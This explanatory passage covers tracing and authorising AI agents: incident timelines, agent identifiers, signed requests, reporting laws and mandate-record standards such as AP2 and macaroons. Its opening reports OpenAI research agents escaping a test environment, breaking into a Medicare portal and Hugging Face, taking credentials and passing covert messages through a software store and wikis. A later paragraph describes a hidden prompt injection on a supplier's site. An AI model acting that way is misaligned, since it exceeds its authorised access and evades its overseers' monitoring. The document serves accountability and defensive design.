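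OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days between the breach and the announcement. It started looking through earlier test runs only after the Hugging Face attack in July, so without that attack it might not have found the Medicare breach. It then waited four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first but now thinks it better to warn people with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI eventually emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

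The government's part took two weeks. Security staff rated the incident "low" in impact, which was reasonable given what they knew, but the rating may explain why the Australian AI Safety Institute heard nothing about it for nine days.

Services Australia relied on OpenAI to tell it what the model had accessed, as well as to alert it to the incident. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing to the minister on 18 September repeated this. OpenAI's later public statement said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. At the time of the briefing, the agency was still reviewing its own logs and had not contradicted the email. An authority that relies on a company's report without a second source can repeat the company's mistakes.

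It is unclear whether the agency could have noticed the breach unaided. Researchers use the portal to look up aggregate statistics, and the agent was also seeking them, so its first requests would have looked ordinary. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. At the inquiry, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

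### Hugging Face: seven days from attack to attribution

Hugging Face noticed much sooner. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July, while the timeline in Fortune (2026), based on Hugging Face's findings, has the attack begin on 9 July. Hugging Face's monitoring flagged the intrusion, and on 16 July the company disclosed it and said it had reported it to law enforcement. By then it had established that autonomous agents were responsible, but it didn't know which model powered them, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weight, so the police had nobody to send an order to. A provider can stop agents that use its hosted model, but probably can't stop agents that run on a downloaded copy.

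OpenAI read the disclosure and, on 17 July, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.) On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its network. Staff linked the activity to ExploitGym but saw no connection with the attack on Hugging Face.

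They made the connection the next day. OpenAI's staff found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and wrote to ask Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of them while responding to the attack, and that its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes.

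Attribution took seven days from the end of the attack and succeeded because two companies compared their records. The server name in Hugging Face's evidence was a good lead, but it did not prove that OpenAI was running the attack, because intruders often work through machines they have broken into. The agents had broken into that OpenAI server as well.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the software store as a message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, two weeks before the compromise began, a monitoring alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the software store to pass each other messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store and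 took it offline, but cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI knew each time whose agents these were. According to its technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication.

Both cases were easier to trace than most future ones will be. OpenAI had developed the models, was running the agents and had set their tasks, so one company held all the records, and it was willing to disclose what had happened. Even so, it is using about 7,000 graphics processors to search some 50 petabytes of data from old test runs, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The company told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. If the furniture maker's purchasing agent broke into a website, the records would be split between the model provider, the cloud company and the furniture maker. A criminal who ran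 an open-weight model would have no reason to tell the victim.

Outsiders sometimes find an agent's traces first. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, but only after Reuters reported that a swarm of them had taken over a German site (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Anyone can read a public wiki, so strange messages are easier to spot there than in a server's private logs.

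### Identifiers for agents

Several researchers have proposed giving agents the equivalent of a number plate. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, have its own identifier, which anyone dealing with the instance could use to look up related information. The paper compares this with aviation, where the identifier of a particular Boeing 747 also leads to information about other 747s. The screw supplier could similarly learn which of the furniture maker's three purchasing agents had placed an order, and whether agents built on the same system had caused trouble elsewhere. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile where an agent can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people.

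An identifier is of little use unless it can be traced to whoever runs the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents*, another 2024 paper led by Chan, combines identifiers with real-time monitoring, so that somebody might notice a problem while it is happening, and activity logs, so that they could reconstruct it afterwards. The paper also considers agents that people run themselves, without a company in between, and suggests that cloud companies and the services agents use could help to supervise them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also led by Chan, adds identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or company. Somebody has to check a passport or a company register once, much as a bank does when it opens an account. None of these measures records what the principal allowed the agent to do, which is what a mandate record is for.

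One serious objection to identifiers is that an agent's operator can leave the identifier off or copy someone else's. Services would therefore have to verify identifiers and refuse agents without one, which would also give operators a reason to adopt identifiers. Another serious objection is that identifiers can compromise privacy. If every purchasing agent carries a permanent number, suppliers can compare records and work out what the furniture maker buys and from whom. Using a different number with each supplier would prevent this, provided the issuer keeps the list connecting the numbers confidential and opens it only to an authority with a lawful request. But investigators would then need the issuer's cooperation, and a foreign issuer may take weeks to respond.

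### Signed web requests

Web services can already verify one kind of identifier. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published a general method for signing web requests, and a working group has since been adapting it to bots and agents under the name Web Bot Auth. It works as follows:

1. The operator of an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other on its own website.
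2. When the agent sends a request, the operator's software uses the private key to compute a signature over selected parts of it, such as the address of the receiving site and an expiry time.
3. The receiving service fetches the published key and checks the signature. Only someone with the private key could have produced it.
4. If the signature is valid, the service knows which operator signed the request, and can admit, limit or refuse it.

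OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses the web for its users, signs its requests this way. A signature is far better evidence than a network address because it still works when the operator changes cloud companies, and nobody can copy an old signature onto a different request.

The signature usually identifies the operator, though, not the customer. If agents of 2,000 ChatGPT users visit the screw supplier and one of them places fraudulent orders, the supplier can tell from the signature only that OpenAI's software sent the orders. Blocking every request with that signature would have a purity of 0.05%. The supplier can block more precisely if the agent also logs in with the user's account, or if OpenAI is willing to trace the orders to a user.

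A missing signature proves little as long as most agents don't sign their requests. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack probably wouldn't have had signed traffic anyway, because they reached the internet by evading the controls through which OpenAI could have signed it. Signing would be more useful against mistakes by agents that use their normal connection. If OpenAI's research systems had signed all their web requests, Services Australia could have found OpenAI's name in its logs, but it would first have needed a reason to look.

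### What agents disclose today

Staufer and colleagues' *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the successor to the index that Kolt co-led, covers 30 widely used agents instead of 67, but in more depth. It records each agent's legal information, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with the wider ecosystem, evaluation and safety. The researchers found no published internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on third-party testing for 23.

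Most of the agents do not disclose by default to the people and services they deal with that they are AI, which makes them harder to trace. At least six use browser descriptions or network addresses that make their traffic look like a person's. Their developers chose this and have a commercial reason for it. Many websites block automated visitors, so an agent that identifies itself as AI may fail to book a table that it could have booked by passing for human.

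Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its Comet browser disguised its shopping agent as an ordinary visitor using Google Chrome. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user should have the same rights as the user. That argument has some force where a shop wants to exclude agents to protect its advertising income, but shops could admit agents without letting them pass as people. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would probably work better if it also stopped large websites from refusing them without a good reason.

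An index of products can't trace an individual copy of an agent. But if more developers published how their agents identify themselves, a service could at least recognise the product and know which company to ask.

### Who has to report an incident, and when

The company that runs an agent may be the only one that knows what the agent did, so a legal duty to report would give authorities information they cannot gather themselves. Ordinary data-breach laws mostly put this duty on the organisation that holds the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, that organisation has 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it, so the deadline never starts if the organisation doesn't notice the breach. Newer AI laws put the duty on the developer or provider.

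| Rule | Deadline after discovery | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | No | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | "Without undue delay"; 5 days for serious cyber breaches under a voluntary code | Probably not | Arguably |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No | Probably not |
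| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | No | Probably not |
| Proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days; sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Probably | Probably |

The last two rows assume that the law had been in force and covered OpenAI's models.

The EU's rule for high-risk systems would not have covered either incident, because neither a statistics search nor a hacking test is a high-risk use. The EU's duty for the most capable models applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that got into the Medicare portal. At Hugging Face, an unreleased research model did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling, took part. Because OpenAI had signed the voluntary code, it arguably had five days to report that incident to the AI Office. It could reply that it had tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual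 safeguards, in a form no customer could buy.

California's law has a much higher threshold. It requires a report mainly when someone has died or been injured, or when a catastrophic risk has materialised. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls outside a test designed to provoke such deception, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the 24-hour rule lets the developer choose an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's deadline is shorter, but its definition of an incident is similar. A quiet intrusion into a statistics website falls well short of either state's threshold.

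The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, would cover far more. Developers would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce when a model tries to circumvent safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if no harm results. They would not have to report behaviour that arises solely in a test designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production and the behaviour doesn't indicate what it would do in production. This exception would not have covered the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had asked for statistics and was not testing whether the model would break in.

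OpenAI might have tried to apply the exception to the attack on Hugging Face. But it was using ExploitGym to measure hacking within an isolated environment, not to provoke an attack on an outside company. The bill separately requires capabilities for serious cyber operations to be reported, with no exception for tests.

With this law in force, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 19 August, 22 days before it emailed Services Australia. For Hugging Face, a deadline counted from 20 July would have made no difference, since OpenAI went public the next day. If the activity its internal team noticed around 26 May was reportable, however, a report would have been due in early June, more than a month before the compromise began. A report on the 27 June alert would have been due by 4 July. But OpenAI could have argued strongly that the exception covered the June activity, because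 it arose in a hacking test. An official reading about odd behaviour in a test might also have reacted as the on-call staff did.

A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. In return, the government could not use a report's contents to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a risk to national security or public safety. This should make companies more willing to report while still letting officials use the information to stop a dangerous agent. The bill went to committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a broader federal bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, followed on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would shorten the deadline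 to 72 hours.

Moran's bill doesn't require anyone to tell the organisation whose systems an agent entered. The developer must tell the Secretary, who must inform leading members of Congress. The bill lets the Secretary share reports with other federal agencies and exempts them from public disclosure, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have met the August deadline in full while Services Australia still knew nothing. Australia is considering its own reporting duty for AI-related cyber incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome. To close the gap, that duty would have to bind foreign developers and require them to warn the affected organisation directly, at an address that somebody monitors around the clock.

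## What is a mandate record, and how is it checked?

Even after the screw supplier traces an order to the furniture maker's purchasing agent, it doesn't know whether the agent had permission to place it. Companies have long solved this problem for human representatives with a power of attorney. If a company sends someone to buy a warehouse, it gives them a signed document that names the company and its representative, describes the purchase, and often sets a maximum price and an end date. The seller reads it before signing anything. Civil-law countries regulate such arrangements through a contract called a mandate. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) models a signed, machine-readable permission for AI agents on the Italian mandate, Articles 1703 to 1741 of the Civil Code, so that lawyers and auditors would already know the rules on scope, delegation and revocation. Racioppi concedes that this legal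 reading is not settled doctrine.

Sellers rarely ask for documents when they take everyday orders, and the law of agency protects them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) explains the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a company may have to honour a deal that a reasonable outsider thought its representative could make, even if the company never gave permission. Nobody knows how courts will apply this doctrine to autonomous software, although a judge held Air Canada responsible for what its website's chatbot told a customer. With a mandate record, the seller can check the agent's permission instead of judging by appearances. A seller that could easily have checked and didn't would probably find it harder to claim that it had reasonably trusted the agent.

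### Identity, authentication and authorisation

An agent's identity is which agent it is, for example the furniture maker's purchasing agent 1. Authentication is proof of that identity, such as a signature made with a key that only this agent holds. Authorisation is what the agent may do. Much of the confusion about agents comes from treating proof of identity as permission.

Suppose the supplier receives a correctly signed order for €30,000 worth of solvent. The signature identifies the sender, as it does on a signed web request, but the supplier can't tell from it whether the furniture maker wanted solvent, how much the agent may spend, or whether the agent may pass the job to another agent. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) add in *Provable Authority* that an agent can produce a valid signature after its principal has narrowed its authority, or on a transaction that differs from the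 one a person approved. They work for ChainIT, which sells a product for this purpose, but their point doesn't depend on the product's merits.

### A record for the purchasing agent

The closest thing to a full specification of such a record is Kroehl (2026), *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force and not an agreed standard. Its fields largely match Racioppi's. An invented record for the furniture maker might look like this:

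| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Record number | 2026-0914 |
| Principal | The furniture maker, with its company registration number |
| Agent | Purchasing agent 1, with its public key |
| Permitted actions | Request quotes, place orders, pay |
| Resources | Screws, glue and fabric from three named suppliers |
| Limits | €5,000 an order; €20,000 a calendar month |
| Start and expiry | 1 September to 30 November 2026 |
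| Right to sub-delegate | Yes, one level down, with no broader authority |
| Revocation address | Where a service can ask whether the record is still valid |
| Signature | The furniture maker's, covering every field above |

In the file, each row becomes a labelled value that software can compare with an order. Because the signature covers every field, an agent that changed 5,000 to 50,000 would invalidate the record. The agent's public key protects against theft, since someone who copies the record can't use it without the matching private key.

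A mandate record can't give an agent more authority than the person who signed it has. If the purchasing manager may spend no more than €3,000 an order, she can't validly authorise an agent to spend €5,000. Kroehl cites guidance Singapore published in May 2026, which recommends that an agent's permissions never exceed those of the person who authorises it. The supplier can't verify the signer's authority from the signature alone, so the furniture maker has to control who may use its signing key.

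### Three orders

When the agent sends an order with its record attached, the supplier's software checks both. Kroehl lists nine checks. Without the ones for badly formed records and for records that work only once, they are:

1. The furniture maker's signature is valid.
2. Today's date falls between the start and the expiry.
3. The agent holds the right private key. It proves this by signing a random number that the supplier has just sent.
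4. The record permits this action.
5. The order respects the limits and other conditions.
6. The furniture maker has not revoked the record.
7. If one agent has passed authority to another, every record in the chain is valid and none is broader than the one above it.

If the software can't complete a required check, it refuses the order. Racioppi's design uses conventional code for all these decisions and excludes language models, so an attacker can't get an order approved by manipulating a model with persuasive text.

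Checking the monthly limit requires information that no single supplier has. If each of the three suppliers counted only its own orders, the agent could spend €20,000 with each, or €60,000 in total. Someone therefore has to keep a common total, and here the furniture maker's payment company does. Every supplier checks with the company before accepting an order. On 14 September the total for the month is €16,200.

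The agent orders 4,000 screws for €240. The order passes every check, the payment company raises the running total to €16,440, and the supplier ships the screws.

The agent then orders fabric for €5,600. The signature, dates and key are all valid, but the price exceeds the €5,000 limit, so the supplier refuses. The furniture maker could still approve the purchase afterwards. Kroehl's draft confines such an approval to that one transaction, so the limit would still apply to later orders.

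The agent might instead split the fabric into two orders of €2,800, each below the order limit. The payment company would accept one, bringing the total to €19,240, and refuse the other, which would bring it to €22,040. But if both arrive at the same moment, the company may check each against the old total of €16,440 and accept both. Blackburn and colleagues prevent this by reserving the amount before approving an order, so that a simultaneous order is checked against the reduced balance. Kroehl's draft predefines a maximum for each transaction but none for the running total, and Kroehl warns that an agent with a limit of 1,000 per transfer can obtain approval for 1,000 again and again.

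Purchasing agent 1 hands the glue orders to a second agent and signs a new record for it. The new record permits only glue, from one supplier, up to €500 an order and €2,000 a month, until 30 September, with no right to delegate further. The second agent orders glue for €450. The supplier checks the second agent's record, then the furniture maker's original record, and compares the two field by field. Every field in the second agent's record is narrower than or equal to the same field in the original, so the order passes and counts towards both monthly limits.

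The supplier would refuse a €450 fabric order from the second agent, even though purchasing agent 1 could place it. It would also refuse the glue order if the second agent's record had a limit of €6,000 an order, because purchasing agent 1 can't pass on more authority than it has. Kroehl's draft requires a refusal whenever the software can't determine which of two permissions is narrower, for instance because the limits are in different currencies and nobody has set a rule for converting them.

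These comparisons do not cap what sub-agents can spend in total. Purchasing agent 1 could create ten sub-agents, each with a limit of €20,000 a month. None of their records is broader than the original, yet together they permit €200,000 a month. The furniture maker is protected only if all the sub-agents' orders count towards one total. Racioppi lists how cumulative limits interact with delegation among the design's unresolved points.

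### The technical building blocks

Much of this can run on technology that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 is the system behind the screens where users allow one service to access their data at another. A traveller who wants an online calendar to show her flights logs in to the airline's website and approves the calendar's request for access. Instead of her password, the calendar service receives an access token, a piece of data that it presents each time it fetches her itinerary.

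*AI Identity* (2026) identifies two assumptions in OAuth that don't suit agents: that a person is present to consent, and that authority passes only once, from the user's application to the service that holds the data. Developers who apply OAuth unchanged to an agent may give it a permanent key with far more access than it needs, or let it reuse its user's token, in which case the service can't tell the agent from the user.

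Ordinary OAuth permissions, called scopes, are short labels such as "read profile". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a standard way to request more specific permissions, such as transferring €45 to a particular merchant. The request has separate fields for the amount, currency and payee, so it could also include the furniture maker's €5,000 limit. But each service defines its own fields, and the standard has no general method for deciding whether one permission is narrower than another. A supplier could work this out for permissions in its own format but not for those written for another supplier, which makes long delegation chains difficult to check.

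Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020) distinguishes two uses: impersonation, where the new token makes the agent indistinguishable from its user, and delegation, where the token names both. If a bookkeeping firm's agent orders paint for one of its forty workshops, a delegation token can show which workshop the order is for and which agent placed it, so the paint supplier can block that agent without blocking the workshop's own staff.

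A token can also list agents that handled the task earlier, but the standard requires services to ignore this list when they decide on access. The list is a history and doesn't prove that each agent had the right to delegate. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose common rules for preserving and validating the whole chain. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to show who acts for whom. A third proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), requires services to validate the entire chain and to ensure that nobody delegates more authority than they hold. As of April 2026, *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format with a verifiable delegation chain.

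Verifiable credentials are signed digital statements about a person, company or program, in a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the signature without contacting the issuer. Kroehl's record is a verifiable credential. According to South and colleagues, these credentials offer better privacy because the holder can disclose only some of the contents. For example, the holder could hide the €5,000 limit from a supplier, who could otherwise use it to decide how much to charge. However, OAuth has much better-tested software for renewing and revoking permissions.

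Macaroons are tokens whose holders can add restrictions but can't remove any. Google engineers and academic researchers introduced them in *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014). They rely on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. It is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If K is a secret key that only the glue supplier holds, a macaroon with two restrictions works like this:

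- code 1 = HMAC(K, record number)
- code 2 = HMAC(code 1, "glue only")
- code 3 = HMAC(code 2, "at most €500")

Purchasing agent 1 holds a macaroon that ends in code 2. It adds the €500 limit by computing code 3, without contacting the supplier, and gives purchasing agent 2 the text of the restrictions along with code 3. Agent 2 would need code 2 to remove the limit, and it can't work that out from code 3. The supplier recomputes the codes, starting from K, and checks that the last one matches the code it received.

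The second agent can therefore never widen its authority. But only the supplier can check the macaroon, because only the supplier knows K, so the furniture maker would need a separate macaroon from each supplier. A macaroon can also require fresh confirmation from somebody else, so the supplier could require the payment company to approve the monthly total. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a formal standard among the reasons not to use macaroons.

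### The authenticated delegation design

South and colleagues assembled some of these parts into a system that would work with existing logins. It links three tokens in four steps:

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and receives an ID token that shows who she is.
2. She registers her agent with the same provider, which issues an agent-ID token. This contains an identifier and, if she wishes, a description of what the agent can and can't do.
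3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two tokens. It sets the agent's limits and expiry date and can include an address for checking revocation.
4. When the agent contacts a service, the service checks that all three tokens are genuine and belong together before it grants access.

The description of the agent can prevent accidents as well as abuse. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor uses a text-only agent to suggest diagnoses, and the patient portal assumes the agent can use everything in the file. The file includes a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process. If the agent's description had included this limitation, the portal could have asked the doctor to watch the video.

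The design poses a privacy risk because the identity provider can see which services each agent uses and could build a detailed profile of its user. Separate identifiers for each service would help here too, but South and colleagues note that they make the system more complicated. Users might also have to sign in separately for each service. The paper reports no tests of the design, so it is unclear how much these problems would matter in practice.

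The concentration of information at the identity provider could be useful to governments. An authority with a lawful order could ask the provider to suspend one agent's token without affecting the user's other agents or the model itself. But the provider could probably suspend millions of agents the same way, so the order would still have to be precise.

### How quickly revocation takes effect

Revoking a mandate ends an agent's authority to act for its principal, while shutting the agent down stops it from running. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, points out that different parties can hold these powers, for example when a vendor runs an agent under a customer's mandate. The furniture maker can therefore revoke its agent's authority without the AI company's help, but the agent keeps running and can still act wherever nobody asks for a mandate.

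The delay before a revocation takes effect depends on when services check for it. The sample token in Lodderstedt and colleagues' standard lasts one hour. Suppose an agent receives such a token at 10:00 and the furniture maker revokes the agent's authority at 10:05. If the supplier checks only that the token is genuine and has not expired, the agent can keep ordering until 11:00. If revocations come at random moments during the token's lifetime, the delay averages half that lifetime.

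The table compares four arrangements for an agent that makes one request a second, such as one that collects prices. It ignores network delays.

| Arrangement | Longest delay | Average delay | Average requests after revocation | Status checks an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked only at issue | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 1,800 | 1 |
| 5-minute token, checked only at issue | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 150 | 12 |
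| Status check, with the answer reused for a minute | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 30 | 60 |
| Status check on every request | Almost none | Almost none | About 0 | 3,600 |

For the purchasing agent, spending limits may matter more than the speed of revocation. It could spend the whole month's €20,000 in four orders, possibly in less than a minute, so even a token that expires after five minutes would last too long. The monthly limit would still cap the loss. An agent that reads confidential files has no comparable cap, because nobody can take back what it has already copied.

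Websites have had the same problem for decades. When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site. If someone steals the key, the company that issued the certificate can revoke it. At first, issuers published lists of revoked certificates, but the lists grew long and were often out of date. Browsers later began checking each certificate with its issuer through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which slowed browsing and revealed to issuers which sites people visited.

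OCSP also failed when users most needed it. Issuers' servers were sometimes unreachable, so most browsers accepted a certificate if they got no answer. An attacker who controlled the connection could block the query, and the browser would accept a revoked certificate. In 2012 Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared this to a seat belt that snaps when you crash, and Chrome stopped checking OCSP by default. Browser makers have since relied more on compact lists of revoked certificates that they send to browsers in advance. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, switched off its OCSP service in August 2025. The industry is also cutting the maximum lifetime of certificates from 398 days to 47 by March 2029.

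Designers of mandate records have tried to stop services from accepting agents whose records can't be checked. Kroehl's draft normally requires a service to refuse an agent if it can't determine whether the record is still valid, and Racioppi's software refuses once its revocation data are older than a set limit. The drawback is that an outage of the status server can stop every agent that depends on it, including those whose mandates nobody has revoked. Blackburn and colleagues vary the check with the risk, accepting a recent stored answer for routine payments and requiring a live one for dangerous ones. This seems the best compromise. The supplier could use a stored answer for €240 worth of screws and make a live check before shipping €4,800 worth of fabric.

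Suppliers also have a stronger reason to check than browser makers did. A supplier that ships goods on a revoked mandate may not get paid, whereas a browser maker loses little if its browser accepts a stolen certificate.

Kroehl's current draft postpones live checks until services have a safe way to send the queries. Until then, a service that can't make the query must refuse any record that includes a revocation address. Kroehl has published 26 test cases so that others can verify their software, but none covers revocation or delegation chains.

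Revocation also has to reach agents further down the chain. If the furniture maker revokes purchasing agent 1's mandate, the glue agent should lose its authority too. Kroehl's draft requires services to reject the glue agent's record once they know about the revocation. With token exchange, this depends on the implementation, because revoking the original token doesn't necessarily affect tokens already obtained in exchange for it. An authority that orders a revocation would therefore also need to ask about sub-agents.

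### From instructions to permissions

Suppose the owner of the furniture company tells the agent, "Keep us stocked with the usual materials, don't overspend, and buy locally if the price is reasonable." Someone can turn "the usual materials" into a list and "don't overspend" into two limits. But no field in the record can capture "if the price is reasonable", because what counts as reasonable depends on the season, the quantity and what other suppliers charge.

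South and colleagues distinguish permissions for resources, such as files, websites and accounts, from permissions for tasks. Conventional software can reliably enforce a rule that an agent may read one folder and not another, but it can't enforce an instruction like "prepare a sensible budget". They propose having a language model translate the user's instructions into precise rules about resources, which the user reviews and conventional software then enforces.

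Every step of this can go wrong. The model may misread a phrase such as "sensitive data", and the user may miss the error, especially in a long list of rules. An attacker may trick the model into writing broader permissions than the user intended. The rules can become outdated as the company adds folders or suppliers. Asking the user to approve each doubtful action avoids some of these errors, but people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading them.

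Racioppi keeps the language for rules small so that each rule can be explained in one line. This makes decisions easy to audit, but it also means that more of the owner's wishes can't be recorded. Racioppi plans to measure what share of real permission needs the language can express. The system is still being built, so nobody knows yet whether that share is closer to 50% or 95%.

An agent can also do harm without exceeding its permissions. In Racioppi's words, "constraints bound *authority*, not *judgment*". If an attacker hides an instruction on a supplier's website, the agent might spend the rest of its monthly allowance on overpriced glue, and every order would pass the check. Narrow limits reduce the damage but don't prevent it.

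A mandate record is more useful to an authority investigating the solvent purchases if it is worded narrowly. If it permits only screws, glue and fabric, the agent clearly lacked permission to buy solvent, although a manager could still have given it an unrecorded instruction. If the record permits "workshop supplies", the solvent may be covered, and the authority learns little about whether anyone at the company wanted it. Companies will probably prefer broad wording, because an agent with a narrow mandate has to stop and ask more often.

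### Who enforces the record

A mandate record has no effect unless some system refuses requests that fall outside it. South and colleagues note that the user often has to rely on the service receiving the request to do this. Racioppi proposes putting a checking program between the agent and its tools and configuring the tools to accept requests only from that program. The agent then can't bypass the checks, at least for tools that the company controls or whose operators cooperate.

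The furniture maker could set this up for its own accounts and persuade its three regular suppliers to join. But if the agent finds an employee's password for a fourth supplier in an old email, it can log in as that employee. The fourth supplier sees what looks like an ordinary customer and has no reason to ask for a mandate. It could require a record with every order, but while few agents carry one, that would mostly turn away honest customers.

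## Which mandate standards exist, and what does each record?

The most developed mandate standards come from the payments industry, because a payment company may have to refund the customer when an agent buys the wrong thing. A supplier that gets paid has little reason to ask for an agent's mandate. A foundation, some software companies and a few individuals have proposed other standards, partly for agents that do more than make purchases.

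### How AP2 ties a mandate to a purchase

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 for agents that buy things on someone's behalf. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, splits the agent's permission into two signed records. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions for a future order, or closed, approving one finished order.

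Suppose the owner of the furniture company wants 4,000 screws as soon as they cost less than €300, and then leaves for the day. The purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate for the screws and an open Payment Mandate for up to €300. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
2. The owner reads and approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen that conventional software controls without any language model.
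3. When the price drops, the agent assembles an order. The supplier signs the final version, including the items and prices.
4. The agent creates a closed version of each mandate and signs it. Both contain the same hash of the supplier's signed order, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters an item or a price.
5. The credential provider, such as the company behind a digital wallet, compares the closed Payment Mandate with the open one and releases a means of payment.
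6. The supplier compares the Checkout Mandates in the same way, checks the hash against the order it signed, and charges the owner.
7. The supplier and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

The shared hash links the payment to the purchase. If the agent tried to pay for €280 of varnish with the same closed Payment Mandate, the hash would not match. An owner who stays at the screen can skip the open mandates and approve the finished order directly.

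AP2 also limits what each company learns. An agent must disclose only the conditions that the recipient needs to check, and the Payment Mandate goes to the payment companies. A supplier therefore doesn't need to see the €300 limit unless it processes its own payments.

The main specification has no procedure for revoking a mandate, but it recommends setting the expiry as early as the task allows. If the owner changed her mind at noon and the mandate ran until midnight, she would have to stop the agent or block the card. The specification also does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so the furniture maker's glue agent would need its own mandate from the owner.

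Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. Two of the alliance's working groups will continue work on the standard, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

### Replay, redirection and manipulated orders

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, identifies two weaknesses in the first version of AP2. eBay would have to check AP2 mandates if its customers' agents used them.

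The first weakness is replay. If an agent gets no confirmation, its software may resend the order, and the customer may pay twice because the mandate is still valid. An attacker who finds a mandate in a log file can do the same on purpose. The second is a failure of context binding, in which someone presents to one merchant a mandate meant for another. This can happen when both merchants use the same payment processor. A program that checks only the signature and expiry date would accept the mandate in both cases.

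Lan and colleagues propose a verifier between the agents and the merchants, with two additional checks. For the first, the mandate includes a signed hash of its context:

context hash = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining the texts. The verifier recomputes the hash from the actual request. If the merchant has changed, the result differs and the verifier refuses. For the second check, each mandate contains a nonce, a value that works only once. The verifier looks up the nonce and marks it as used in a single step, so two simultaneous requests can't both succeed. The nonce prevents a second payment to the right merchant, which would pass the hash check. The context hash is still needed to prevent a first payment to the wrong merchant.

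In simulations with a mock merchant, the verifier stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions a second. A comparison system stopped none, but Lan and colleagues built it without either check, so a difference was almost certain. The simulations support the claim that the remedy is fast enough to use, but they don't show how often real payment services would make these mistakes.

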